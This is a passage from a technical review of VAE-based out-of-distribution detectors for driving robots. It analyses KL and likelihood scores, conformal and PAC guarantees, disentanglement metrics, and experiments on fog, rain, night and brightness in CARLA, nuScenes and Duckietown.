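*Multi-Mode Quantum Annealing for Generative Representation Learning with Boltzmann Priors* (2026) argues that both parts of the KL divergence should rise for anomalies. For a normal latent variable, the first part, μ² + σ², grows as the code moves into regions that the prior makes improbable, and by this argument anomalies should land there. The second part, −ln σ², grows as the code narrows, and anomalies should have narrow codes because the encoder never learned to widen them for such images. But narrow codes give a detector little help if familiar images have them too. In the example above, an unfamiliar image with the same narrow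 code and a mean of 0 still gets the lowest score.

*Interpreting Rate-Distortion of Variational Autoencoder and Using Model Uncertainty for Anomaly Detection* (2020) also presents a higher KL for anomalies as an intuition. Its supporting assumption is that the encoder's distribution is close to the true posterior, which is the distribution of codes that Bayes' rule gives for the image under the decoder. But the encoder learned to approximate the true posterior only on familiar images, so the assumption is weakest for unfamiliar ones.

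Another argument implies that some unfamiliar images should score low. *Remedying uncertainty representations in visual inference through Explaining-Away Variational Autoencoders* (Catoni, Martos and colleagues, 2024) considers what an encoder should do as an image loses contrast. At zero contrast the image carries no information, so the code should equal the prior, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Its KL divergence would then be 0, lower than that of any familiar image with an informative code. Dense fog removes contrast, and so does darkness if the camera doesn't compensate. A KL detector would therefore score these images as very familiar if its encoder handled uncertainty perfectly.

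Catoni and colleagues checked this on a VAE trained on small patches of natural scenes. As contrast fell, the means moved towards the prior as they should, but the variances did not change as required. The shift in the means may be enough on its own to cause a missed alarm. In the one-variable example, an image with a mean of 0 scores below the familiar average unless σ² falls from 0.09 to less than about 0.034.

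The experiment supports the argument better for fog than for night. The program subtracted each patch's average brightness before encoding it, so the encoder could not tell a dark patch from a bright one. A street-scene encoder usually receives the brightness, and a nearly black frame might push a brightness-sensitive latent variable far from 0. The experiment's VAE also had a linear decoder and a prior other than the standard normal.

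To improve the variances, Catoni and colleagues add a latent variable that scales the whole image. When its value is small, the other latent variables tend to collapse to the prior. This represents uncertainty better, but a KL detector that used only the other variables would be more likely to miss fog, so it would need to include the scaling variable too.

### What the measurements show

The few direct measurements disagree. In the handwritten-digit test by Vasilev and colleagues, the KL score fell below chance for six of ten novel digits. In *WAIC, but Why?*, Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) had more success with the KL score of VAEs trained on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. They concluded from this that codes learned by a generative model are more useful for OOD detection than codes learned by a classifier. Their VAEs had a flexible, learned prior, so the result may not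 apply to a robot's detector with a fixed standard normal prior.

*Tractable Representation Learning with Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) fitted a distribution to the training codes and measured how probable other codes were under it. For a VAE trained on handwritten digits, the codes of familiar and unfamiliar datasets had much the same range of probabilities, which made detection "almost impossible". This measure differs from the KL score, but both depend on unfamiliar images having unusual codes.

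*Kullback-Leibler Divergence-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Flow-Based Generative Models* (2020) has a theorem that gives a guarantee for flow-based models, which reversibly transform an image into a code. The paper notes that the theorem does not cover VAEs. A VAE's encoder discards information, so two very different images can get the same code.

### Why simple images can seem familiar

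Reconstruction error can also miss fog and darkness, because a low-contrast image is easy to reconstruct. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a clear street scene has a pixel variance of 0.04. Fog that cuts the contrast to a quarter reduces the variance by a factor of 16, to 0.0025. A decoder that outputs a uniform grey image with the right average brightness would then have a mean squared error of only 0.0025 per pixel. If familiar scenes normally have an error of 0.005, the foggy scene would have half the normal error, even though the decoder reproduced none of its detail.

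A related problem appears in experiments on likelihood, the probability density that a generative model assigns to an image. A VAE cannot compute the likelihood exactly, but its training objective with β = 1, the reconstruction term minus the KL term, is a lower bound on the log-likelihood. If unfamiliar images have a higher bound than familiar ones on average, then their reconstruction loss, their KL divergence or both must be lower on average. At least one of the two alarms would then rate unfamiliar images as less unusual, on average, than familiar ones.

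Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found such a reversal in likelihoods in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They trained three kinds of model, including VAEs, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. All three assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset than to CIFAR-10. Averaging the likelihoods of five flow-based models made almost no difference. However, a flow-based model trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10.

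Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) repeated the test in *Likelihood Regret* and added random noise and single-colour images. The table gives the average number of bits per pixel value that each model trained on CIFAR-10 needs to describe an image. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

| Test images | VAE | Glow, a flow-based model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 4.12 | 4.05 |
| House numbers | 3.63 | 2.65 |
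| Single colour | 2.49 | 0.76 |
| Random noise | 5.98 | 9.38 |

Changing β does not solve the problem. Xiao and colleagues trained beta-VAEs on CIFAR-10 with β set to 0.1, 0.5, 5 and 10, then used the likelihood to detect images of house numbers. The AUROC stayed between 0.15 and 0.19, far below the 0.5 expected by chance.

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the reversal to the spread of the pixel values. The house numbers have roughly the same average colours as CIFAR-10 but vary less around them. Suppose a one-dimensional model has learned a standard normal distribution. Data with the expected variance of 1 have an average log-density of −1.42, while data with the same mean and a variance of 0.25 average −1.04. The second group is unlike the training data, but more of its values lie near the peak. Their formal analysis covers only one simplified type of flow-based model and assumes equal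 means. They also found that greying images, which moves every pixel towards the middle of the range, raised the likelihood. Fog also reduces contrast, though it can change the average brightness too.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues attribute the problem to image complexity in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019). They measure complexity by how far a lossless program such as PNG can compress an image. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and likelihood was below −0.9. In a controlled test, they averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks until each image was one flat colour, and the likelihood rose as the images became simpler. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the failures as most common when the new data are simpler than the training data.

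On this account, fog should lower the reconstruction error and make an alarm less likely, because it removes detail. Rain streaks add detail and should have the opposite effect. Night could do either, because darkness hides detail but real cameras add noise in low light. Simple images are likely to be missed mainly when the decoder has learned to produce something like them. In the tests by Xiao and colleagues, a VAE trained on pictures of clothing against a black background needed more bits for single-colour images than for the clothing, and using its likelihood to detect them gave an AUROC of 0.93.

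### Proposed repairs

Serrà and colleagues correct the likelihood by subtracting the compressed size, in bits per pixel value, from the number of bits that the model needs:

S = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A large S means that the general-purpose compressor does better on the image, compared with the trained model, than it does on familiar images. Using S with Glow raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950. The experiments covered Glow and PixelCNN++, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, but no VAEs.

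In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) trained ordinary autoencoders on one handwritten digit at a time. The network trained on zeros, with 16 latent variables, rebuilt some other digits better than about half of the zeros held out of training. They suggest that the decoder can extend the patterns it has learned to codes far from those of its training images, so an unfamiliar digit may get a distant code and still have almost no reconstruction error.

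To catch such cases, they add a distance in latent space to the reconstruction error. This Mahalanobis distance measures how far a code lies from the average training code, adjusted for the spread of the codes and the correlations between them. They divide both measures by their standard deviations on held-back familiar images so that neither dominates the sum. With the network size that worked best for reconstruction error alone, the combined score was better for eight of the ten digits. The AUROC rose from 0.778 to 0.836 for 8 but fell from 0.920 to 0.802 for 5.

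A much wider bottleneck can make reconstruction error less useful. With the digit 2, its AUROC fell from 0.900 with four latent variables to 0.652 with 798, because the wider network could copy almost anything.

Likelihood regret, the score that Xiao and colleagues propose, measures how badly the encoder has handled an image:

1. The program encodes the image and computes the training objective for it.
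2. It freezes the decoder and adjusts the encoder to maximise the objective for that one image.
3. The score is the improvement.

The encoder's first estimate for a familiar image should already be close to the best one, so the improvement is small. It is usually larger for an unfamiliar image. The method therefore uses the gap between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior, which *Interpreting Rate-Distortion of Variational Autoencoder and Using Model Uncertainty for Anomaly Detection* assumes is negligible.

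Xiao and colleagues compared these repairs on a VAE trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows the AUROCs.

| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Complexity-corrected (PNG) | Latent Mahalanobis distance | Likelihood regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.008 | 0.994 | 0.027 | 0.998 |
| House numbers | 0.193 | 0.912 | 0.279 | 0.875 |
| Faces | 0.465 | 0.641 | 0.576 | 0.714 |
| Single colour | 0.258 | 1.000 | 0.431 | 0.974 |
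| Random noise | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.983 | 0.994 |

The complexity correction fails on noise because a VAE's likelihoods differ less between datasets than Glow's do. The VAE assigns noise only 1.86 more bits per pixel value than familiar images, and subtracting the noise's large compressed size removes this difference.

The problems with Mahalanobis distance may also affect the KL score. If the average codes of familiar images are uncorrelated and equally spread around 0, this distance ranks images in the same order as the sum of μ² in the KL formula. How well distance in latent space works depends heavily on what the network was trained on. On the CIFAR-10 network, handwritten digits scored as less unusual than familiar photographs in about 97% of pairs, but on a network trained on clothing, the same kind of score detected the digits with an AUROC of 0.877.

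Likelihood regret had no outright failure, but it is slow for a robot. It took just under 0.3 seconds per image. In that time, the camera in the CARLA experiments would deliver about four more frames. It also needs the decoder, which the smallest robot detectors discard.

A fix that needs less computation would be to treat unusually low scores as suspicious. Choi and colleagues explain why the most probable point can be atypical. In a standard normal distribution with 784 dimensions, the density is highest at the origin, yet nearly all samples lie about 28 units away. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea to test whether likelihoods are typical. The test detected several of the datasets that likelihood alone had missed. Xiao and colleagues object that it judges a batch of images rather than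 a single one. This is less of a drawback on a robot, where the last 20 frames can serve as the batch.

For the KL detector, engineers could rank each image's score from both ends of the calibration set and double the smaller p-value. Fog that produced abnormally low scores would then raise the alarm. High scores would take longer to detect, since a p-value of 0.01 would become 0.02. The change wouldn't help with unfamiliar images whose scores fall in the middle of the familiar range.

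### What the disentanglement scores mean

Naming the cause of an alarm requires latent variables that each respond to a different factor. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee such variables from unlabelled images alone. If one set of independent latent variables explains the images, infinitely many other sets explain them equally well, even though each variable in those sets mixes all the original ones.

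As a simple example, suppose that rain r and brightness b are independent standard normal variables. One network uses r and b as its latent variables. Another uses the rotated pair (r + b)/√2 and (r − b)/√2, which are also independent and standard normal, and its decoder reverses the rotation before drawing the image. Both networks produce the same images with the same probabilities, so they fit any data equally well. In the second network, each latent variable carries about 0.35 nats of information about rain, which makes the gap between them, and the MIG, zero.

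In practice, training a beta-VAE can favour unmixed codes over mixed ones, because the model gives each latent variable its own variance and allows no correlation between their noise. If rain needs a precise code and brightness only a rough one, mixing them would require correlated noise, which the model can't represent, so the unmixed code gives a lower loss. But training favours whichever directions suit reconstruction, and these need not match the factors that people name.

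Ramakrishna and colleagues avoid part of the theorem by using labels, but they use them only to choose among trained networks, not in the training loss. Their best MIGs were 0.0018 for CARLA and 0.0006 for nuImages, a collection of real driving photographs labelled for traffic and pedestrians. For a factor with three equally common levels, a MIG of 0.0018 is a gap of 0.002 nats out of a possible 1.10. These values give almost no support for calling one latent variable the rain variable and another the brightness variable.

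The CARLA study's MIGs may not even differ from zero. MIG subtracts the second-highest information estimate from the highest, so it cannot be negative, and random error pushes it upwards. Suppose a program sorts 500 draws from each of 30 latent variables into 20 bins and compares them with three equally common rain levels. Even if no latent variable is related to rain, the top two estimates will typically differ by about 0.005 nats, which gives a MIG of about 0.004. The CARLA study may have estimated the information differently, so this calculation does not prove that its MIGs are noise. Recomputing MIG with shuffled rain and brightness labels would show whether they are.

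A detector with a low MIG can still be a good general alarm, and this one reached an F1-score of about 97% in simulation. But the low MIG weakens the explanation that the detector works because its latent space is disentangled.

The bound in *Fixing a Broken ELBO* confirms that Ramakrishna and colleagues mislabelled the informative latent variables in their scatter plots. If a latent variable's mean stays within 0.1 of 0 and its variance stays between 0.9 and 1.1 for every familiar image, its KL divergence never exceeds 0.008 nats. The variable therefore carries at most 0.008 nats of information about the image or about rain.

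A latent variable's code must change from image to image to be informative, so distance from the prior is not enough. A variable that stayed at a mean of 4 for every image would have a high KL but carry no information, because the whole KL would come from the divergence of the pooled codes from the prior. Training discourages this. The average position of a cluster in a scatter plot doesn't show whether the code changes between images.

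### What conformal prediction guarantees

The limit of 5% false alarms at a corrected p-value of 0.05 holds if the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new image's score is then equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores.

This reasoning holds for any score, even a random number, but the share of OOD images the detector catches depends on the score. Random scores would meet the 5% limit on false alarms and catch only 5% of OOD images. If fog produced lower KL scores than all familiar images, the detector would miss every foggy frame and the guarantee would still hold.

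Even the false-alarm limit assumes that images are exchangeable, and video frames are not. Ramakrishna and colleagues acknowledge this and, following Cai and Koutsoukos, treat the frames in a short window as if they were. Their car moved at 0.5 metres a second, or about 4 centimetres per frame, so a 20-frame window covers less than a metre of road. Shuffling those nearly identical frames might make little difference, but the guarantee also requires them to be exchangeable with the calibration images, which come from eight different drives.

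In their VAE detector, Cai and Koutsoukos treat the p-values of several reconstructions of one image as independent because the reconstructions are exchangeable. But the reconstructions all share the same original, so their p-values may not be independent. If ten nearly identical reconstructions of a familiar image each have a p-value of 0.05, the martingale reaches about 2,000. Around 5% of familiar images could produce a value that high, whereas the chance would be at most 1 in 2,000 if the p-values were independent.

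Engineers could recover a guarantee on the false alarm rate by treating each drive as one observation. They would record the highest alarm total from each familiar drive and rank the highest total from a new drive against these. This works if the drives are exchangeable, even though the frames within them are not. But with eight calibration drives, the lowest possible p-value is 1/9, or about 0.11. Limiting false alarms to 5% of drives would take at least 19 calibration drives, however many images each contained.

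### Bounds on missed alarms

*PAC-Based Formal Verification for Out-of-Distribution Data Detection* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2022) uses a different kind of guarantee. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which means that the error rate is below a chosen limit with a chosen level of confidence. Prashant and Easwaran sample from a VAE's latent distribution, count how often the samples violate set constraints, and use the count to bound the detector's error.

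If a detector misses more than a share ε of some kind of OOD image, the chance that it catches N independent examples in a row is less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. For ε = 5%, this chance falls below 1% at N = 90. An engineer who tests 90 independent foggy images without a miss can therefore be 99% confident that the detector misses at most 5% of such images. To lower that limit to 1% with the same confidence, the engineer needs 459 images without a miss.

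Unlike a conformal p-value, a PAC bound can therefore cover missed alarms, but it applies only to the distribution that supplied the samples. Ninety foggy images provide no bound for glare. The samples must also be independent, and 90 successive frames from one foggy drive are far from independent. When the samples are latent codes instead of new photographs, the bound also depends on the encoder mapping images of real fog to the part of the latent space that the samples cover.

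## Tests on recorded images: night, rain and brightness

In an offline test, researchers run a detector on stored images and compare its alarms with labels. They can give several versions of a detector the same images, and they can add rain or change the brightness without changing the rest of the scene. These tests work well for checking whether familiar and unfamiliar images get different scores. They cannot show whether the steering network would have failed on the images that raised an alarm, unless researchers run that network too. They also cannot show how a warning would have changed the drive, because stored images stay the same whatever the robot does.

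### Day and night in nuScenes

Sundar and colleagues used nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each, with short descriptions of the time of day, weather and traffic. They trained a separate beta-VAE for each factor they wanted to monitor and read one latent variable from each network. The time-of-day network learned from 1,000 daytime images. The team then built the detector in four steps:

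1. They trained networks with β from 1.0 to 1.9 and with 5, 10, 20 or 30 latent variables, and kept those with a low training loss.
2. They ran these networks on a validation set of day and night images, looking for a large reconstruction error. The candidates had similar errors, so the team chose the one with the lowest average KL divergence. It had a β of 1.8 and 30 latent variables.
3. For each latent variable, they compared the average KL divergence on the training images with the average on the validation images. The sixth latent variable showed the largest difference.
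4. They set a threshold that most training images scored below and most validation images scored above.

They followed similar steps for traffic and pedestrians. Each test used 100 new images that matched the training condition and 100 that did not.

| Factor (familiar / unfamiliar) | Familiar test images flagged | Unfamiliar test images flagged | Training images above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
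| Time of day (day / night) | 1% | 95% | 25% |
| Traffic (low / high) | 10% | 74% | 30% |
| Pedestrians (none / many) | 0% | 100% | 8% |

The night images scored high, which is encouraging because in theory dark images could get low KL scores and pass as familiar. But step 3 ignores the direction of the difference, so on another dataset it could select a latent variable whose KL divergence falls at night. A threshold that catches only high scores would then miss the night images. The study also doesn't compare the method with a simple baseline such as average pixel brightness, which might separate most day images from night images without a neural network.

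The false alarm rates look too low. A quarter of the daytime training images scored above the threshold, so about a quarter of new daytime images of the same kind should too, but only 1% did. The paper describes the familiar test images as coming from the same scene, so they probably varied much less than the training images. On a varied daytime drive, the false alarm rate would probably be closer to 25% than to 1%.

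The perfect pedestrian result does not show that the detector responds to pedestrians, because the chosen latent variable may have responded to heavy traffic or to some other difference between the two sets of scenes. The unfamiliar images contained both pedestrians and heavy traffic, and the traffic detector used the same images. None of the networks could reconstruct the pedestrians, and the alarm threshold was a KL divergence of only 0.06.

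The description of the traffic detector is also inconsistent. In the text, the team chooses a network with five latent variables but then uses the fifteenth latent variable. The table of results lists 30 latent variables and a different β.

Sundar and colleagues acknowledge that the traffic and pedestrian detectors were unreliable when the background varied a lot. Background information then filled all the latent variables, and increasing the number of variables to 100 did not help. The researchers also expected that judging each image separately would cause many false alarms, and they planned to combine evidence over time, as the later CARLA detector does.

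### Missing pedestrians in nuImages

Ramakrishna and colleagues tested their full detector, including the martingale and CUSUM, on a small part of nuImages. They trained it on four scenes with both traffic and pedestrians, and a street counted as unfamiliar if it lacked one or the other. An emptier street is unlikely to endanger a car, so the test measured sensitivity to changed content, not protection against bad weather.

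The test used two short sequences, both from sunny days. The detector raised no alarms on the 30 images in the familiar sequence. In the unfamiliar one, it flagged 65 of 70 images, missing the first five while it accumulated evidence. nuImages has two images per second, so this delay lasted 2.5 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 35 metres.

The 65 flagged images count as one successful detection, because the alarm started once and then stayed on. The familiar sequence is also weak evidence of a low false alarm rate. It lasted about 15 seconds, and the martingale window held 30 images. If the window started empty, it filled up only at the last image.

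The team lowered the CUSUM weight from 14 for CARLA to 2 for nuImages, and the alarm threshold from 100 to 10. Their nuImages plots of ln M extend only to 10, so with a weight of 14 the CUSUM total would probably never have risen. Conformal p-values put all novelty scores on the same scale, but unfamiliar images can still be more unusual in one dataset than in another.

The results for identifying the cause are mixed. The pedestrian reasoner missed the first nine unfamiliar images and flagged the rest. The traffic reasoner raised two false alarms in the familiar sequence, perhaps because a vehicle blended into the background. It raised no alarms in the unfamiliar sequence, but the paper describes the traffic there as within the training range for most images in one passage and as mostly zero in another. If it was zero, the reasoner missed a real change.

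Ramakrishna and colleagues list several difficulties with real driving data:

- The scenes contain time gaps, especially after the split into training and test images.
- The labels cover only broad categories such as cars and pedestrians, and extracting them takes a lot of preprocessing.
- Trees, traffic signals, shadows and reflections affect the latent variables. Along with sun glare, such details slowed the growth of the martingale.
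- The dataset lacks scenes in which a factor changes gradually, which makes it hard to choose latent variables.
- Similar scenes that differ in only one factor are hard to find.

### Digital rain and brightness on Duckietown images

*Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran, 2022) avoids some of these difficulties by using images recorded in a laboratory, on an eight-metre track in the miniature town Duckietown, with five different backgrounds. A program drew rain over the images and changed their brightness. On the program's scales, familiar images had a rain strength of up to 0.003 and a brightness between −0.5 and 0.5. Unfamiliar images had a rain strength of 0.004 to 0.01, or a brightness outside that range. The lightest unfamiliar rain was only slightly heavier than the heaviest familiar rain.

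The team wanted a faster detector, so they tried to shrink the input images without losing accuracy. They used genetic algorithms, which repeatedly combine and randomly alter the best candidates found so far. The candidates differed in image size, resizing method and use of colour. Each candidate's fitness was the harmonic mean of its AUROCs for rain and brightness. A harmonic mean is pulled towards the lower of two values, so a candidate had to detect both conditions to score well.

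One candidate, which used colour images of 26 by 26 pixels, had an AUROC of 0.823 for brightness but 0.5, or chance, for rain. Each pixel in these images covers about 74 pixels of the original detector's 224-by-224 input. Shrinking an image this much preserves a change in overall brightness but can erase thin streaks of rain.

| Detector | Image width in pixels | Colour | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
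| Original | 224 | Colour | 0.831 |
| Best large | 212 | Greyscale | 0.837 |
| Best medium | 86 | Greyscale | 0.813 |
| Best small | 29 | Greyscale | 0.802 |

The best small detector used images only three pixels wider than those used by the detector that failed on rain. Its fitness of 0.802 is possible only if both AUROCs are at least 0.67, so the few extra pixels and the switch to greyscale together made a large difference. Yuhas and colleagues also found that AUROC varied with the resizing method, even between images of the same size. Across all candidates, brightness was easier to detect than rain. The original detector's separate AUROCs cannot be determined from its fitness of 0.831, and its rain AUROC could be as low as 0.71.

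Adapting the detector to Google's Coral chip caused a different failure. The original encoder used the leaky ReLU activation function, which can output negative numbers. The chip did not support it, so the team switched to ordinary ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The encoder represented each variance by its logarithm, and most of these logarithms were negative. Because ReLU raised them to zero, no variance could fall below 1, and the partial disentanglement disappeared.

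The earlier one-variable example shows why this limit is so damaging. In that example, the means of familiar images have a variance of 0.91, σ² is 0.09 and the average KL divergence is 1.20. If σ² cannot go below 1, the variance of the means has to be about eleven times as large to keep the same signal-to-noise ratio, which raises the average KL divergence to about 5.06. Training penalises such an increase heavily, and β was 2.32 in this detector, so the encoder tends to discard information instead.

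The team solved the problem by making the encoder output the variance itself, which is never negative. This gave a higher disentanglement score than the original network's. Anyone who moves a KL detector to new hardware should therefore check the encoded variances as well as the speed.

### How digital rain differs from real rain

Digital rain of this kind consists of streaks drawn over a finished picture. Real rain also hides distant objects and wets the road, which reflects lights. The sky is often darker, and the camera may change its exposure in response. Drops on the lens blur parts of the view.

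Drawing rain on a dry image changes nothing else in it, so any difference in score between the two versions comes from the streaks. With real photographs, a detector might respond to the grey sky instead. But results on drawn rain may not carry over to real rain. Real rain changes more of the image, which could make it easier to detect, but its streaks may be fainter than drawn ones, which could make it harder.

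The type of artificial rain and the scene behind it both affect the result. Feng, Ng and Easwaran (2021), in *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications*, built a KL detector with a β of 1.4 and nine latent variables, as in the earlier version of the CARLA detector. They trained it on nuScenes images and, separately, on images from Synthia, a simulated driving dataset. They tested it on rain that Synthia's simulator had generated as part of the scene, and on rain that they had drawn over dry images with animation software.

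When rain was drawn onto Synthia images, the detector's AUROC was below 0.5. At a threshold that caught 95% of the rainy nuScenes images, the detector also flagged about 94% of the dry ones. Its precision was 0.504, and flagging every image would have given 0.5 because the test had equal numbers of dry and rainy images. Precision was higher for the simulator's own rain, at 0.600, though a different mix of dry and rainy images may explain part of the gap.

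A second VAE detector, based on reconstruction error, also scored below 0.5 on rain drawn over Synthia images, but it scored 0.871 on nuScenes. Feng and colleagues suspect that white streaks stand out more against the darker nuScenes images. They also measured image entropy, which is higher when neighbouring pixels vary in more complicated ways. Fog lowered entropy considerably, but rain hardly changed it. This weakens the idea that rain should be easy to detect because it adds detail.

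Changing brightness digitally has similar limits. Darkening a daytime image does not add the headlights, street lamps or sensor noise of a real night. Brightening it cannot reproduce how sun in the lens washes out one part of the view.

### Real changes of light

*Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment* used real light instead. The team drove a Duckiebot on three indoor tracks and one outdoor track in low, medium and high light. They treated low and medium light as familiar and high light as unfamiliar. The network had 30 latent variables and a β of 1.4, the same values as in the CARLA tests.

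The AUROC was 0.852. At the reported alarm setting, the detector caught 95.5% of the unfamiliar images but also flagged 25% of the familiar ones, a high false alarm rate for a detector that already uses a martingale and a CUSUM. If 100 of every 10,000 images on a drive were too bright, the detector would flag about 96 of them, along with 2,475 familiar images. Fewer than 4% of the alarms would be genuine, so a robot that stopped at every alarm would hardly be usable.

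The experiment shows only that the detector can often identify scenes that are brighter than those in its training set. It does not cover night driving, because the team counted low light as familiar.

### Why a low training loss is not enough

The same team tested three ways of compressing the detector to fit a small computer:

- **Quantisation** stores the network's weights as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit numbers. This reduced the model from 67 MB to about 18 MB. The best variant, which allows for the rounding during training, had a higher AUROC than the uncompressed detector.
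- **Pruning** sets the smallest weights to zero. The training objective, measured on the pruned network, hardly worsened until about 60% of the weights were gone. The AUROC had already dropped sharply after about 50%.
- **Distillation** trains a smaller network to imitate the original. Removing a fully connected layer cut the network from 17 million parameters to 7 million. Removing a convolutional layer, which picks out local patterns in the image, left 400,000 parameters but gave a worse AUROC.

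In the quantisation tests, the variant with the lowest loss did not have the highest AUROC. The loss measures how well the network handles familiar images, and it includes a reconstruction term that the detector never uses. Detection depends on the gap between familiar and unfamiliar KL scores. Suppose familiar images average 5 and unfamiliar ones 8. If compression adds 3 to every score, the loss gets worse but the ranking stays the same. If it adds 3 only to the familiar scores, the two groups have the same average and detection gets much worse.

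The team saw the harmless kind of change in another VAE detector, which reads the motion between frames instead of the images. Compression raised the KL scores of familiar and unfamiliar samples by similar amounts, so the AUROC changed little. But when the team set roughly 90% of the weights to zero, the scores of both groups collapsed, and so did the AUROC.

Engineers therefore cannot tell from the training loss whether a compressed detector still works. They have to test it on unfamiliar images, so they need those images during the design process.

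### Using unfamiliar images to design the detector

In all these studies, the networks learned their weights only from familiar images. But a detector also depends on choices that people or search programs make outside of training, and several teams used images of the unfamiliar condition to make them.

| Study | What the unfamiliar images helped to choose |
|---|---|
| Sundar and colleagues | The network, the latent variable and the threshold |
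| Yuhas and colleagues | The image size, the resizing method and the use of colour |
| *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment* | How far to compress the network |

If a team uses the same images to choose a detector and to test it, the detector will tend to look better than it is. Suppose the average KL divergences of 30 latent variables differ between day and night images only by chance. The largest of the 30 differences will typically be about 2.3 standard deviations from zero, whereas a latent variable picked in advance would show such a large difference only about 2% of the time. The team would believe it had found a variable that responds to night, and would discover the mistake when it tested that variable on new images.

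Sundar and colleagues avoided this mistake by keeping their test images out of both training and validation. Yuhas and colleagues report the fitness of the best detectors from as many as 240 evaluations and do not mention separate images for a final test. The best large detector beat the original by only 0.006, which could easily be luck.

Sundar and colleagues used night images to design a detector and then showed that it recognises other night images. This is weak evidence that it would recognise fog, smoke or a dirty lens, and the main reason to use a novelty detector is to catch conditions that nobody thought to collect images of. If engineers already have plenty of night images, they can train an ordinary classifier to tell night from day, which would probably be more accurate.

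The Duckietown results show that a detector design can work for one kind of image change and fail for another. The detector with 26-pixel colour images scored a respectable 0.823 on brightness but did no better than chance on rain. If the team had scored candidates on brightness alone, they would have missed this failure.

Using known hazards during design is still reasonable. A delivery robot will certainly meet rain and darkness, and its engineers should check that the detector responds to both. The compression team lists the need for unfamiliar images as a limitation and adds that its case study assumes they come from one particular distribution. The results therefore apply to the hazards used in design, and the detector's performance on others is unknown.

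To estimate performance on unforeseen conditions, engineers could make every choice using familiar images plus images of, for example, rain and darkness, and then test once on fog. Repeating this with a different condition held back each time would show how much the result depends on knowing the hazard in advance. None of the three studies in the table did this. Ramakrishna and colleagues came closer in CARLA. They chose latent variables using only familiar levels of rain and brightness, and one of their test scenes changed the road, a factor they had not used for that choice.

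### Training latent variables to follow the weather

Another way to avoid using unfamiliar images to choose latent variables is to assign the variables before training. *Out of Distribution Reasoning by Weakly-Supervised Disentangled Logic Variational Autoencoder* (Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran, 2022) reserved one latent variable for rain and another for the city. It used weak supervision, in which the network received groups of images and the information that two groups differed only in rain, or only in city, but no label for each factor.

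The training images came from two simulated cities in CARLA, with low or moderate rain. Besides the usual reconstruction and KL terms, the training loss had two new parts:

- An adaptation term penalised the network if the rain variable had similar codes for low and moderate rain.
- An isolation term penalised it if any other latent variable changed between those two groups.

The same terms applied to the city variable. The loss combined them using fuzzy logic, in which a rule can be partly satisfied.

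At run time, the detector finds the two clusters that familiar images form in the rain variable, one for each rain level, and flags an image that fits neither. If the clusters lie at −2 and 2, it can flag an image with a code of 0. The KL score would miss that image because it compares the code with the standard normal distribution, which is centered at 0.

The team tested the rain variable on dry scenes, familiar rain and heavy rain, and the city variable on a third city. They compared the results with those of a network they had built using the method of Ramakrishna and colleagues. The information columns give the mutual information, in nats, between each factor and the two most informative latent variables.

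| Method | Factor | Information in best variable | Information in second best | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly supervised | Rain | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Weakly supervised | City | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| Ramakrishna and colleagues' method | Rain | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Ramakrishna and colleagues' method | City | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

A factor with two equally common levels has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, so the city variable carried almost all the available information and the rain variable about half. From these figures, the mutual information gap is about 0.74 for the weakly supervised network and about 0.007 for the other network. The older method had also selected the same latent variable for both factors, although a different one carried slightly more information about the city. This helps explain the AUROC of 0.25, which is far below chance.

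The comparison covers only how well the methods identify a cause, for which the older method used one latent variable per factor, and not the general alarm, which used several. The search for the older method's β was also limited to values from 2 to 10, which excluded the 1.4 that Ramakrishna and colleagues had chosen for their own CARLA images.

Rahiminasab and colleagues also report a puzzling split for the rain test, with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images. The numbers are equal only if images of the new city with familiar rain are counted as unfamiliar. A rain variable unaffected by the city could not have detected those images, so its AUROC could not have exceeded about 0.88. Either the test was not evenly split, or the city also affected the rain variable.

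Compression weakened this detector more than is apparent from the summary figures. *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees* (Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran, 2025) reports that the full encoder had AUROCs of 0.97 for rain and 0.88 for the background, the factor previously called city. With half the neurons removed from each layer, these fell to about 0.86 and 0.80. For rain, the share of image pairs that the detector ranked in the wrong order rose from 3% to 14%. Compression also shrank the encoder from 12.4 MB to 4.4 MB and cut its running time on a small computer's processor from 132 to 54 milliseconds per image.

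The guarantees in the title are bounds on the average training losses for new images from the same distribution as the training images. They limit how much the small encoder's codes can differ from the full encoder's on familiar scenes, but not the number of missed alarms in heavy rain or in a new city.

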